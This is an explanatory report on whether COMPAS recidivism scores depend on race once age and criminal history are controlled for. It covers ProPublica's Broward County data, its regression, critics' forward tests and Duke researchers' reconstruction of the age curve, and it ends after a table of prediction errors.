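# Whether COMPAS scores depend on race once age and criminal history are controlled for

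## COMPAS, the Broward County data and four meanings of "depends on race"

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that courts, jails and probation agencies in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to commit another offence. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998 and still sells it. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with later criminal charges and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. It claimed that black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have been labelled higher-risk. It also claimed that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of similar age and criminal history. Other researchers soon reanalysed the same records and disputed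 the claim about similar defendants in particular. The dispute has been hard to settle because the company keeps its formula secret and the records contain only some of the information that goes into a score.

### What agencies use COMPAS for

COMPAS has risk scales, which predict an outcome such as a new offence or a missed court date, and needs scales, which describe problems a caseworker might try to fix, such as debt, unstable housing or drug use. The company's manual, *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), counts forty-one scales in the core product and encourages agencies to choose among them. A pretrial office might run only the scales for failure to appear in court. A probation department might sort its caseload with the recidivism and violence scales, then give the full assessment only to people who score moderate or high.

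Pretrial release made COMPAS famous, but it seems to be a small part of the tool's market. *National Tools*, an undated count of pretrial instruments, found it in 11 counties with a combined population of 4.3 million. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, draft dated January 2026) puts the number of jurisdictions using it at any stage of criminal justice in the hundreds. Staff at that New Mexico jail give COMPAS to new arrivals within 72 hours and use the result to assign housing. Severson used 40,170 bookings from 2021 to 2024 to test whether the assigned security level predicted misconduct inside the jail. The study shows that agencies still rely on COMPAS and researchers still validate it, but it has no direct bearing on the Florida dispute, which is about new arrests after release.

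The Broward County sheriff's office commissioned a study of COMPAS's accuracy from Florida State University. Blomberg, Bales and colleagues delivered it in 2010, six years before the controversy over the tool, as *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, but they may also have affected sentencing. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. After adoption, defendants with low scores were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable defendants had been before, and those with high scores were much more likely to be. Confinement fell for both black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because their scores differed.

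Broward County has probably stopped using COMPAS for pretrial release. OPPAGA, the research office of the Florida legislature, surveys the local programmes that supervise defendants awaiting trial, and Broward's programme answered the surveys for 2023 and 2024. For 2023 the programmes reported nine risk tools between them, and COMPAS was not one. For 2024 they reported ten, but *County Pretrial Release Programs* (OPPAGA, 2025) names only nine of them, again without COMPAS. The surveys do not cover probation or the classification of jail inmates, so the county could still use COMPAS for those.

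### From questionnaire to decile

A COMPAS score is based on an interview and a criminal record. In Broward, most defendants answered the questionnaire when they were booked into jail. The software groups the answers into subscales, intermediate scores that each summarise several related items. The formula for a risk scale then weights and combines some of those subscales with facts such as age to produce the raw score.

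Many accounts of COMPAS describe it as a model with 137 variables. The questionnaire is indeed that long, but most of it feeds the needs scales. When an article in the journal *Science Advances* wrote in January 2018 that COMPAS predicts recidivism from 137 inputs, the company objected in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of those items play no part in the risk score. In 2016, in a report answering ProPublica, the company had listed seven inputs to the general recidivism score:

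- Criminal Involvement, a subscale that measures the extent of a person's record
- drug problems
- current age
- age at first adjudication, the first time a court ruled on a case against the person
- number of prior arrests
- arrest rate
- Vocational/Educational, a subscale covering work and schooling

Race is not one of the seven listed inputs. The 2018 response says there are six inputs but doesn't name them, and the company has not explained the discrepancy. Five of the seven listed inputs measure age or criminal history, so controlling for age and history accounts, at least roughly, for most of what goes into the formula. The other two are Drug problems and Vocational/Educational. If black and white defendants of the same age and record differ on those two, their scores will also differ, even though the formula does not use race.

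According to Severson, the separate score for violent recidivism uses history of violence, history of noncompliance, vocational and educational problems, current age and age at first arrest. Outsiders know the inputs to both scores but not the weights, which the company treats as proprietary, so they cannot run the formula on the same person with different inputs and compare the results.

Judges and officers see a decile score from 1 to 10, which ranks a defendant against a reference population called a norm group. The company sorts the norm group's raw scores from lowest to highest and divides them into ten equal parts. The defendant's decile score is the part into which his or her raw score falls. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* explains that a person with a 4 looks less risky than 60% of the norm group and more risky than 30%. The norm data came from more than 30,000 assessments at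 prisons, jails, parole offices and probation offices across the country in 2004 and 2005, and each agency chooses which part of that population to use for comparison. A decile score is therefore not a probability of reoffending. The same raw score can give a 5 at one agency and a 6 at another, and a step from 3 to 4 does not necessarily mean the same increase in risk as a step from 8 to 9.

COMPAS labels deciles 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica grouped medium and high together as higher risk because the company's own guide said both drew more attention from supervision agencies. The choice is defensible, but it sets a low threshold. The guide also calls the medium band "average", so many of the people ProPublica counted as higher risk had scores in the middle range for a population of offenders.

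### The Broward County data

Nearly every analysis in the dispute uses records that ProPublica's reporters assembled, as described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to obtain scores for all 18,610 people whom the Broward sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They discarded assessments from parole, probation and other later stages, which left 11,757 people assessed before trial. They then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, covering the period up to April 1, 2016, and added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state. Race in the data is the category that the sheriff's office entered.

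The COMPAS file and the court file had no common identifier, so the reporters matched people by name and date of birth. Misspelt names and wrong dates produced some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found an error in 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

To decide who had reoffended, the reporters first identified the arrest that had led to each COMPAS assessment. They looked for a case with an arrest or charge date within 30 days of the assessment, and dropped people for whom they found none. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, the period that the company's guide sets for the score. They excluded traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court hearing, charges for crimes that predated the assessment, and some municipal violations. For violent recidivism they used the FBI's list: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated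 assault.

These definitions measure contact with the police rather than conduct. Someone who commits a crime but escapes arrest counts as a success, and someone the police arrest in error counts as a failure. If police arrest black residents more readily than white residents for the same behaviour, that difference affects both the prior record and the outcome.

The file has other gaps, several of which the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet* lists. It contains only charges from Broward County, so a defendant with a long record in neighbouring Miami-Dade can look like a first offender, and the file can miss new offences by people who move away. The two-year follow-up period starts at the assessment, so a defendant who spends months in custody afterwards has less time in which to reoffend. Most important for the question of race, the file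 has the scores but not the questionnaire answers. It includes age, sex, charges and age at first offence, from which analysts can build rough versions of the criminal history inputs, but it has no measure of drug problems, work or schooling.

Computer scientists nonetheless adopted the file as a standard benchmark, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits ProPublica's work with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness. As a result, many apparently independent studies of COMPAS share the same county, the same two years and the same flaws.

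### How the two groups differ, and how the errors fall

Before COMPAS scored anyone, black defendants in Broward were on average younger than white defendants (32.7 years against 37.7) and had more prior arrests (4.4 against 2.6). Within two years, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. These base rates are both too high because of a data-processing error in the two-year file. The formula gives higher scores to younger people and people with longer records, so black defendants would score higher on average even if nothing else about them mattered. The raw difference in scores is large, with 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants classified as higher risk at ProPublica's cut-off.

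To see where the tool went wrong, ProPublica sorted the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up by label and outcome. (Its regressions use a smaller sample of 6,172 because they also require details of the current charge.) The counts for the two largest groups were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
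| New arrest, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had labelled higher risk. It was 45% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had labelled low risk. It was 28% for black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966). Both differences put black defendants at a disadvantage, because they were more often wrongly labelled higher risk and less often wrongly labelled low risk.

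The racial disparity in false positive rates remained when ProPublica counted only deciles 8 to 10 as high risk. The rates dropped to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which narrowed the gap in percentage points but increased the ratio. For the violence score, the false positive rates were 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 38% and 63%, respectively.

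The same table also supports a much more favorable description of COMPAS. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 1,369 of 2,174 black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) went on to have a new arrest. A tool has predictive parity when those shares are equal. COMPAS comes fairly close, and its higher-risk label was, if anything, slightly more often right for black defendants. ProPublica reported these figures too, as the rates at which the score "correctly predicted recidivism", and its headline accuracy of 61% is the same measure for all defendants together. Counting lower-risk labels as well, COMPAS classified about 65% of all 7,214 defendants correctly.

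Both calculations are correct. They divide the same counts by different totals, and a reader who hears only "63% against 59%" will form the opposite impression of COMPAS from a reader who hears only "45% against 23%".

### Four questions in one

The claim that COMPAS scores depend on race can mean at least four things, not all of which need be true of the same tool.

People who say the scores depend on race may mean that the formula uses race as an input. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, says it does not. The weights are secret, but that matters little here because a weight can only apply to an input that is in the formula. We do have to rely on the company's word about what the inputs are, but both of ProPublica's findings could be true even if the company is right.

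"Depends on race" may mean that black and white defendants of the same age and with the same record get different scores. This is a claim about conditional probability. ProPublica's regression supported it, finding that black defendants were more likely than white defendants of the same age and history to get a decile score of 5 or more. But analysts can compare only the records in the Broward file, which lacks arrests elsewhere that COMPAS may have counted. Controlling for age also means assuming a particular shape for the relation between age and score. If that shape is wrong, part of the effect of age can look like an effect of race, because the two groups differ in age by five years. Later work on this question has therefore largely focused on reconstructing how the formula handles age.

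A third charge is that COMPAS uses proxies for race, meaning other inputs that carry information about it. The Vocational/Educational subscale is an obvious candidate, given unequal access to schools and jobs, and such proxies could explain a gap between people of the same age and record. Criminal history could also be a proxy, and the test in the previous paragraph would then miss it. Suppose that race affects how often the police arrest someone, and that arrests raise the score. Prior record is then a mediator, a step on the path from race to score, and comparing only people with equal records removes the part of the racial difference in scores that comes through arrests. Finding no gap would therefore not refute this charge. Bahl and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the scores contain racial bias because they rest on historical data that mirror existing inequities.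 Without the questionnaire answers, researchers have had to study proxies indirectly, by trying to imitate the scores from the variables they do have or by bringing in data on neighbourhoods.

Finally, the claim may be that the tool is wrong at different rates for black and white defendants, as the table above shows it was. That comparison does not control for age or criminal record. It compares all black defendants without a new arrest to all white defendants without one, and there is no reason to expect the two groups to be alike in age or record. A crude rule that labels everyone under 25 higher risk and everyone else low risk takes no account of race. Yet if a larger share of the black defendants without a new arrest are under 25, the rule will wrongly flag a larger share of them. Studies that replace COMPAS with rules based only on age and prior record test how much of its error-rate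 gap could arise in this way.

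## ProPublica's regression: higher scores for black defendants of similar age and record

Age and criminal history account for some of the difference between the scores of black and white defendants in Broward County. In 2016 ProPublica used a statistical model to test whether a gap remained between defendants who were alike in those respects. Its main article reported that black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score for crime of any kind, and 77% more likely to get one for violent crime. The article said the test "isolated the effect of race" from age, sex, criminal history and later offending. Critics objected to how the model handled those factors and to the question ProPublica used it to answer.

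### The two models

ProPublica used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several characteristics changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the others stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. The outcome was whether COMPAS had labelled a defendant medium or high risk rather than low.

ProPublica fitted one model to the general recidivism score, for 6,172 defendants, and another to the violence score, for 4,020. Both included race, sex, age in three bands, the number of priors (earlier offences that the reporters found in county records), whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. In the violence model, only a new arrest for a violent offence counted. The main coefficients were as follows, with odds ratios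 in parentheses.

| | General score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.477 (1.61) | 0.659 (1.93) |
| Hispanic | -0.428 (0.65) | -0.064 (0.94) |
| Under 25 | 1.308 (3.70) | 3.146 (23.2) |
| Over 45 | -1.356 (0.26) | -1.742 (0.18) |
| Each prior | 0.269 (1.31) | 0.138 (1.15) |
| Female | 0.221 (1.25) | -0.729 (0.48) |
| Misdemeanour charge | -0.311 (0.73) | -0.164 (0.85) |
| New offence within two years | 0.686 (1.99) | 0.934 (2.54) |
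| Constant | -1.526 | -2.243 |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the number by which that characteristic multiplies the odds. The comparison groups are white defendants, men, people aged 25 to 45 and people charged with felonies. Black defendants' odds of a higher general score were 1.61 times those of white defendants who matched them on everything else in the table. The standard error of 0.069 gives that odds ratio a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 1.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

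Being black was associated with the same increase in the odds of a higher general score as about 1.8 extra priors, based on the ratio of the race coefficient to the coefficient for one prior. For the violence score, the equivalent was nearly five priors. Age mattered more than race in both models, and being under 25 multiplied the odds of a higher violence score by 23. Hispanic defendants, whom the sheriff's office records as a separate race, had significantly lower odds of a higher general score than comparable white defendants.

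### From 0.477 to "45 percent more likely"

An odds ratio of 1.61 means that black defendants have 61% higher odds of getting a higher score than comparable white defendants, not a 61% higher probability. Converting the odds ratio into a difference in probability requires a starting probability, and ProPublica's figure uses the one implied by the regression's constant. That is the probability for a defendant whose other variables in the table are all zero, meaning a white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, facing a felony charge, who is not arrested again in the following two years.

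His odds of a higher score are *e*^(-1.526), or 0.217, which is a probability of 0.217 / 1.217, or about 0.18. An otherwise identical black man has odds of 0.217 × 1.61, or 0.350, and a probability of 0.350 / 1.350, or about 0.26. The second probability is 1.45 times the first before rounding, which is why he is described as "45 percent more likely" to get a higher score. For the violence score, the same calculation gives probabilities of 9.6% and 17.0%, a ratio of 1.77.

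The 45% holds only for that pair of men. For other men charged with felonies, the same coefficients imply other percentages:

| | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 45, no priors, no new arrest | 18% | 26% | 1.45 |
| Over 45, no priors, no new arrest | 5% | 8% | 1.56 |
| Under 25, no priors, no new arrest | 45% | 56% | 1.27 |
| Under 25, three priors, new arrest | 78% | 85% | 1.09 |

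The ratio shrinks as the starting probability rises, since no probability can exceed 100%. But ProPublica presented the 45% figure as true of black and white defendants in general. Northpointe's 2016 critique, quoted in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, called the ratios "miscalculated and misinterpreted". The arithmetic is correct for a man with no priors, so the charge of misinterpretation is better founded than the charge of miscalculation. The odds ratio of 1.61 is a safer summary, but it too rests on an assumption. Because the model has a single term for being black, the odds ratio has to be the same at every age and for every criminal record.

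### How well the model controls for age and record

The regression puts a man of 26 and a man of 44 in the same age band, but COMPAS uses exact age and gives the younger man more points. If the black defendants in that band are younger on average than the white ones, their scores will be higher because of their age, and the race coefficient will include that difference. The same can happen among people under 25 and over 45.

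*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) also focuses on age in its critique of ProPublica's regression. It gives the median age at assessment as 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. It argues that a model with the wrong shape for age could produce a significant race coefficient even if COMPAS used neither race nor any proxy for it other than age and criminal history. The paper describes ProPublica's model as linear in age, but the table ProPublica published uses three age bands. The 2020 journal version, which has the same title, says more loosely that ProPublica "assumed a specific form for age". The objection still applies to a model with three bands, because it treats everyone within a band as the same age, while the effect of age changes from year to year.

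A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that age differences within the bands probably explain some of the race coefficient in the general model, but not all of it. That coefficient is a little over a third of the difference between the under-25 band and the middle band (0.477 against 1.308). If typical members of those two bands are 12 years apart and the odds fall evenly in between, black defendants would have to be more than four years younger than white defendants in the same band for age to account for the whole coefficient. Across all ages, the gap is five years between the means and six between the medians, but some of it arises because more black defendants are in the youngest band, which the model already takes into account. Age could more easily explain the violence result, because the race coefficient there is only a fifth of the difference between bands and a gap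 of two and a half years within bands would be enough.

Priors raise a similar problem. The model adds 0.269 to the log-odds of a higher score for each prior, whether it is the first or the twentieth, so ten priors multiply the odds by almost 15 and twenty multiply them by more than 200. COMPAS scores probably don't rise this way. If the first few arrests count heavily and later ones hardly at all, the model's estimates will be too low for short records and too high for long ones. Because black and white defendants have different numbers of priors, these errors could affect the race coefficient, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether they would raise or lower it.

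A count of priors also leaves out parts of a criminal record that Northpointe says it uses, such as the arrest rate and the person's age when a court first ruled on a case. Two 30-year-old men with four priors each are identical in ProPublica's model even if one had his first case at 15 and the other at 28, though the second man should get a lower COMPAS score. If black defendants tended to enter the system younger, the resulting difference in scores would appear in the regression as an effect of race.

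ProPublica's Broward file is also missing questionnaire answers. Rudin and colleagues added probation records to the file and could reconstruct all four items in the Criminal Involvement subscale, but they had none of the twelve items in Vocational/Educational or the ten on substance abuse. Even if the answers to those 22 questions account for the entire gap, ProPublica was right that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record. But its regression had not "isolated the effect of race", because it cannot separate race from factors that are correlated with race and missing from the data.

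Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on a slightly modified version of the data and again found a large and statistically significant coefficient for race. This confirms ProPublica's calculation but does not test whether a better treatment of age would change the answer. They acknowledged that adding a nonlinear age term to the regression could reduce the problem, but instead estimated the age curve separately and subtracted it from the scores. They also mentioned two other teams' models of the score, one of which allowed a nonlinear effect of age, and criticized both for relying on the same limited set of variables.

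### Later arrests and the "reverse" regression

The oddest control in the model is whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. COMPAS scored these defendants in 2013 and 2014, before any such arrest, so the arrest cannot have influenced the score. Rudin and colleagues pointed this out. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also did so in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in *Federal Probation* in September 2016. They suspected that ProPublica had confused its dependent and independent variables.

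ProPublica included later arrests in the model to address Northpointe's argument that black defendants as a group had more new arrests, so an accurate tool would give them higher scores. In its public answer to the company, ProPublica agreed that this was true but called it "not the whole story", since the regression still showed a gap after accounting for differences in reoffending. The technical response adds that the gap appeared both with and without later arrests in the model.

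If so, the timing problem does little to weaken the finding. Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants, and people with new arrests had higher scores, so controlling for later arrests would normally reduce the race coefficient. But the control also doesn't do what ProPublica wanted, because it removes only part of the difference in risk between the groups. A new arrest is a crude measure of how risky someone was, since many people at high risk avoid arrest and some at low risk do not.

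It also left the reporters with less data. They had scores for 11,757 people assessed before trial, and they could have modeled the score alone without following any of them for two years.

Northpointe called ProPublica's approach a reverse regression and said that models of this kind were misspecified. Studies of risk tools usually test how well the score predicts later arrest. ProPublica's model instead treats the score as the outcome and includes the later arrest among the explanatory variables. ProPublica replied that it "wasn't trying to predict who would recidivate" and wanted to know whether race was related to getting a high score. This is a good answer to the general complaint, because anyone who wants to know what goes with a high score has to make the score the outcome. If the later arrest were left out, every explanatory variable would precede the score, since age, race and prior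 record all exist before COMPAS produces it.

### The forward test

Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that it predicted equally well for black and white defendants. Flores and colleagues tested that claim by checking whether race still helped to predict a new arrest after controlling for the score. They borrowed the method from educational and psychological testing, whose professional standards treat a test as biased if the same score implies different results for different groups. For example, an admissions test would be biased if women did better at university than men with the same mark.

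Flores and colleagues used ProPublica's file but kept only the 5,278 black and white defendants. Among people of the same age and sex, black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of a new arrest. Once the model also included the COMPAS decile score, that odds ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. Each additional decile multiplied the odds of arrest by 1.30, with practically no difference between the groups. The score also ranked people about equally well within each group. A randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant without one 70% of the time among black defendants and 69% among white defendants. Flores and colleagues concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of arrest regardless of race.

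Flores and colleagues' evidence for the violence score is weaker than they made it sound. The odds ratio for black defendants fell from 1.57 to 1.24 when they added the decile score, and they described the remaining difference as insignificant. But their fit statistics show that adding race improved the model by 5.15 on the chi-square scale, which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.02. That meets the conventional 5% threshold, though not the 0.001 threshold they recommended for samples of more than 10,000. Black defendants had more violent arrests than white defendants with the same score, age and sex, which is the opposite of what the usual accusation of bias would predict. It is also unclear why Flores and colleagues reported 3,967 black and white defendants in the violence file when ProPublica had counted 3,377.

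ProPublica had also published a test of how well the scores predicted new arrests among black and white defendants. It used a Cox model, which compares how soon people in different groups have a new arrest and can therefore include defendants with less than two years of follow-up. The sample was 10,314 defendants. Among white defendants, those labelled high risk had new arrests at 3.61 times the rate of those labelled low risk. Among black defendants, the ratio was 2.99. For medium against low risk, the ratios were 2.32 for white defendants and 1.95 for black defendants. ProPublica inferred that the score "is performing differently among racial subgroups".

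The *p*-values for these differences were just under 0.06, and Flores and colleagues accused the reporters of torturing the data to get a result. If the differences are real, the gap between high and low risk was narrower for black defendants mainly because those with low scores reoffended more often than white defendants with low scores. According to the coefficients in the same model, low-risk black defendants had new arrests at 1.32 times the rate of low-risk white defendants. Among high-risk defendants, the ratio was 1.09. For the violence score, ProPublica found no significant difference of this kind.

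The technical response nevertheless claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. ProPublica's own counts contradict this, with new arrests for 63% of black and 59% of white defendants labelled higher risk. The mistake came from relying on the likelihood ratio, which measures how far a label shifts a group's odds of reoffending but not what those odds were to begin with. The response also reported that, after correcting for age, sex and priors, ProPublica had found higher-scoring black defendants to be "less risky than comparable white defendants". That would be a more serious finding, since it would suggest that COMPAS gives black defendants higher scores than their later arrests justify. But the passage switches between the risk at a given score and the difference in risk between high and low scores, and it is hard to tell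 which the adjusted model measured.

Some of the other complaints in the rejoinder have little bearing on whether scores depend on race. Flores and colleagues said that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole and that ProPublica should not have tested them on defendants awaiting trial. But Broward County did use the scales on those defendants, and whether it should have done so does not affect whether their scores differed by race. They also accused ProPublica of equating a difference in average scores with bias. That accusation is unfair, because the regression was meant to go beyond averages by controlling for age and criminal history.

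### Why both results can be true

The forward test compares arrests among defendants with the same score, while ProPublica's regression compares scores among defendants of similar age and record. A tool can pass the forward test and still show a racial gap in the regression. In an invented example, 100 black men and 100 white men are all 30 years old and have two priors. Sixty of the black men and 30 of the white men are unemployed, and in both groups 50% of the unemployed men and 30% of the employed men are arrested again. A formula that labels the unemployed men higher risk passes the forward test, because black and white men with the same label are rearrested at the same rate. But it labels 60% of the black men and 30% of the white men higher risk, although they are the same age and have the same record.

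The reverse can also happen. A formula might use only age and prior record in a county where the police arrest black residents more readily than white residents who behave the same way. Black and white defendants of the same age and record would get identical scores, so ProPublica's comparison would find no racial difference. But the forward test could fail, because black defendants would have more new arrests than white defendants with the same score.

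A formula that used race directly could still pass the forward test. Before Flores and colleagues added the decile score to their model, black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of arrest of white defendants of the same age and sex. If a developer added points for being black to match that difference, the two groups' arrest rates at each score would move closer together, and the tool would look less biased by this test. The odds ratio of 1.09 is good evidence that COMPAS scores have a similar meaning for black and white defendants in Broward. It cannot show that the scores are independent of race given age and record, and the models that produced it did not control for prior record.

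## The Duke reconstruction: removing the effect of age from the score

ProPublica's regression grouped defendants into three age bands, so some of its race coefficient may come from age differences within a band. A more exact test would use the true relation between age and score, but Northpointe had not published it. Rudin and colleagues at Duke University tried to recover it from the Broward County scores. They then subtracted the effect of age from each defendant's score and tested whether race helped predict the remainder. Race helped a little, and they concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, among people of the same age and criminal history. They make a strong case that COMPAS handles age differently from the way its manual describes. Their conclusion about race is less secure, because race can improve prediction only slightly even when there is a fairly large difference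 in scores between races.

### The published formula

The group started from an equation in equivant's *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), a later edition of the manual for agencies that use the tool. The equation gives the raw score for violent recidivism as the sum of five terms:

violent score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocational/educational × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

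Each *w* is a secret weight, and the five weights may all differ. The last three inputs are subscales, which together draw on up to 26 questionnaire items. Only the two age terms have minus signs, so scores are lower for people who are older or who were first arrested later in life. Rudin and colleagues understood the manual to mean that the general recidivism score has the same form, with Criminal Involvement, Substance Abuse and Vocational/Educational as its subscales.

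An equation of this kind is linear, so an extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount at 20 as at 60. Outsiders can check this without knowing the weights. For people whose current arrest is their first, age at first arrest equals current age. If they also have the lowest possible value on every subscale, only the two age terms remain, and their score is their age multiplied by the sum of two negative weights. Everyone else of the same age should score higher, either because their first arrest came earlier or because a subscale adds something. On a plot of raw score against age, the lowest points should therefore form a straight line sloping downwards, with all other defendants above it.

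### The lower edge of the scores

Rudin and colleagues made that plot for both scores. The lowest points formed a clean, curved edge that fell steeply among young defendants and flattened out among older ones. A computer program calculates COMPAS scores, so they should contain no random noise apart from mistakes in the inputs, and random variation is a poor explanation for such a smooth curve.

To describe the edge, the group first fitted polynomial curves to the lowest scores and removed fewer than ten people per score who fell more than 0.05 points below them, on the assumption that their ages were wrong. They then kept the people near the edge who had no known criminal history and whose first arrest was at their current age. They fitted a chain of straight segments to 100 such people for the general score and 92 for the violence score. For the general score the segments were:

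- up to age 33.27: −0.056 × age − 0.181
- from 33.27 to 49.82: −0.033 × age − 0.961
- from 49.82 upwards: −0.021 × age − 1.534

A year of age thus lowers the general score by 0.056 points for a defendant in his twenties and by 0.021 points for one in his fifties. The violence score has a steeper start. It falls by 0.205 points a year up to about age 22, then by 0.070 up to about 35, by 0.040 up to about 48 and by 0.026 after that. The fitted equations imply the following minimum raw scores:

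| Age | General score | Violence score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| 20 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| 30 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| 40 | −2.3 | −3.8 |
| 50 | −2.6 | −4.2 |
| 60 | −2.8 | −4.4 |

Raw scores can be negative, and a higher number always means higher estimated risk. The Duke group used raw scores because deciles also depend on the norm group an agency chooses.

### What the curve assumes

The lower edge shows the effect of age alone only if four conditions hold. At most ages, the file must contain at least one person who was first arrested at that age and has the lowest possible value on every subscale. The formula must be additive, meaning that each input contributes a separate amount. Inputs other than the two ages must never reduce the score. The lowest score at any age must belong to someone with no earlier arrest and the lowest possible value on every subscale.

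Most of this is plausible. It would be odd for a risk tool to lower someone's score because of an extra conviction. The group could also confirm that, at most ages, the file contains people who were first arrested at their current age and have zeros on all four Criminal Involvement items. They had no answers to the 22 questions on work, schooling and drugs, so they could not check that these people had the lowest values there too. But they noticed that people of the same age at the bottom of the plot often had exactly the same raw score, in one case seven of them. One would expect such ties if the score had reached a floor, because people with different problems with jobs or drugs should have different scores.

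The group also checked whether differences in sample size could explain the curve. The file has many more young defendants than old ones, and a larger sample is more likely to include extreme values. They drew at most 150 people of each age, fitted the curve again, and got almost the same result.

Young defendants still pose a problem for the method. The Vocational/Educational items ask whether people have a diploma, a job and a skill, and how much of the past year they spent at work or in school. Perhaps few arrested 18-year-olds have the best answer to every item. If so, the lowest scores at 18 would include some points for work and schooling, and the edge would be steeper at young ages than the true effect of age. This error seems most likely at the very steep start of the violence curve, because that part covers only a few years of age.

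The group's name for the curve, the contribution of current age, is also slightly misleading. By their own reasoning, the curve combines current age with age at first arrest, because the two are equal for the people on the edge. For a 30-year-old first arrested at 16, subtracting the curve removes the contribution of a first arrest at 30. If the manual is right that an early first arrest raises the score, this is less than the contribution of a first arrest at 16, so the remainder still includes an increase for the early arrest. This matters for any comparison by race in which one group tended to have earlier first arrests, unless the comparison also controls for age at first arrest.

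Despite these difficulties, the data do not fit the straight line in the manual. Rudin and colleagues allowed that Northpointe might have entered age in a linear way and that the edge might curve because age is related to other inputs in this population. One possible source is the arrest rate, which the company listed in 2016 as an input to the general score. If the rate is one arrest divided by the number of years in which someone could have had one, it drops quickly at first and then levels off, as the edge does. But this explanation requires COMPAS to count the current arrest, and by the group's reading of the manual, it does not. Whatever the source of the curve, a comparison of defendants by race that controls for age has to allow for it.

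### How age bands can create a race effect

The curve can be used to estimate how much of a racial difference ProPublica's age bands could have produced. A formula that used only age and followed the general curve exactly would give −1.86 to a 30-year-old and −2.03 to a 33-year-old, a difference of about 0.17 points (three years at 0.056 points per year). If all the black defendants in the 25-to-45 band were 30 and all the white defendants were 33, a regression that controlled for age only by band could not attribute that difference to age. It would attribute it to race, although the formula does not use race or anything correlated with it except age.

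The size of the problem depends on where people fall within the age band. Between 40 and 43, the same three-year difference accounts for only 0.10 points. For the violence score, the problem is worst in the under-25 band. ProPublica's model treats an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age, but according to the fitted curve, the minimum violence score falls by 0.92 points between those ages, nearly as much as the 1.09 points it falls between 25 and 45. A two-year age difference between groups of defendants aged about 20 would account for 0.41 points, as much as a six-year difference among people in their late twenties.

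Rudin and colleagues called the age bands a poor approximation, particularly at younger ages, and the curve supports their claim. We can't determine from the curve how much of ProPublica's race coefficient came from the bands, because that depends on how much younger black defendants were than white defendants within each band.

When the Duke researchers reran ProPublica's regression on 5,759 defendants, they kept the three age bands and got a race coefficient of 0.521, slightly larger than ProPublica's 0.477. Replacing the bands with their age curve, or with age in single years, would have shown directly how much of that coefficient remains, but they tested for the effect of race in a different way.

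### Predicting what is left, with and without race

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the fitted age curve from each defendant's raw score and called the result the remainder. If the assumptions hold, the remainder contains whatever the subscales contributed, plus the amount added for an early first arrest. The researchers then trained four kinds of statistical model to predict the remainder, each with and without race as an input: linear regression, random forests, boosted trees, and support vector machines. Random forests and boosted trees combine many small decision trees, and support vector machines can also fit curved relationships.

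They added race because criminal history had explained surprisingly little of the remainder. They reasoned that the missing questionnaire items, on work, schooling and drugs, might account for a large part of it, and they expected those items to be highly correlated with race. Race would then stand in for the missing items, and including it should make the model predict the remainder much better.

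The tables show root mean square error, which is roughly the typical distance, in raw score points, between the predicted and actual remainder, so lower values mean more accurate predictions.

| | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score, without race | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
| General score, with race | 0.562 | 0.524 | 0.506 | 0.514 |
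| Violence score, without race | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.452 | 0.462 |
| Violence score, with race | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.443 | 0.447 |

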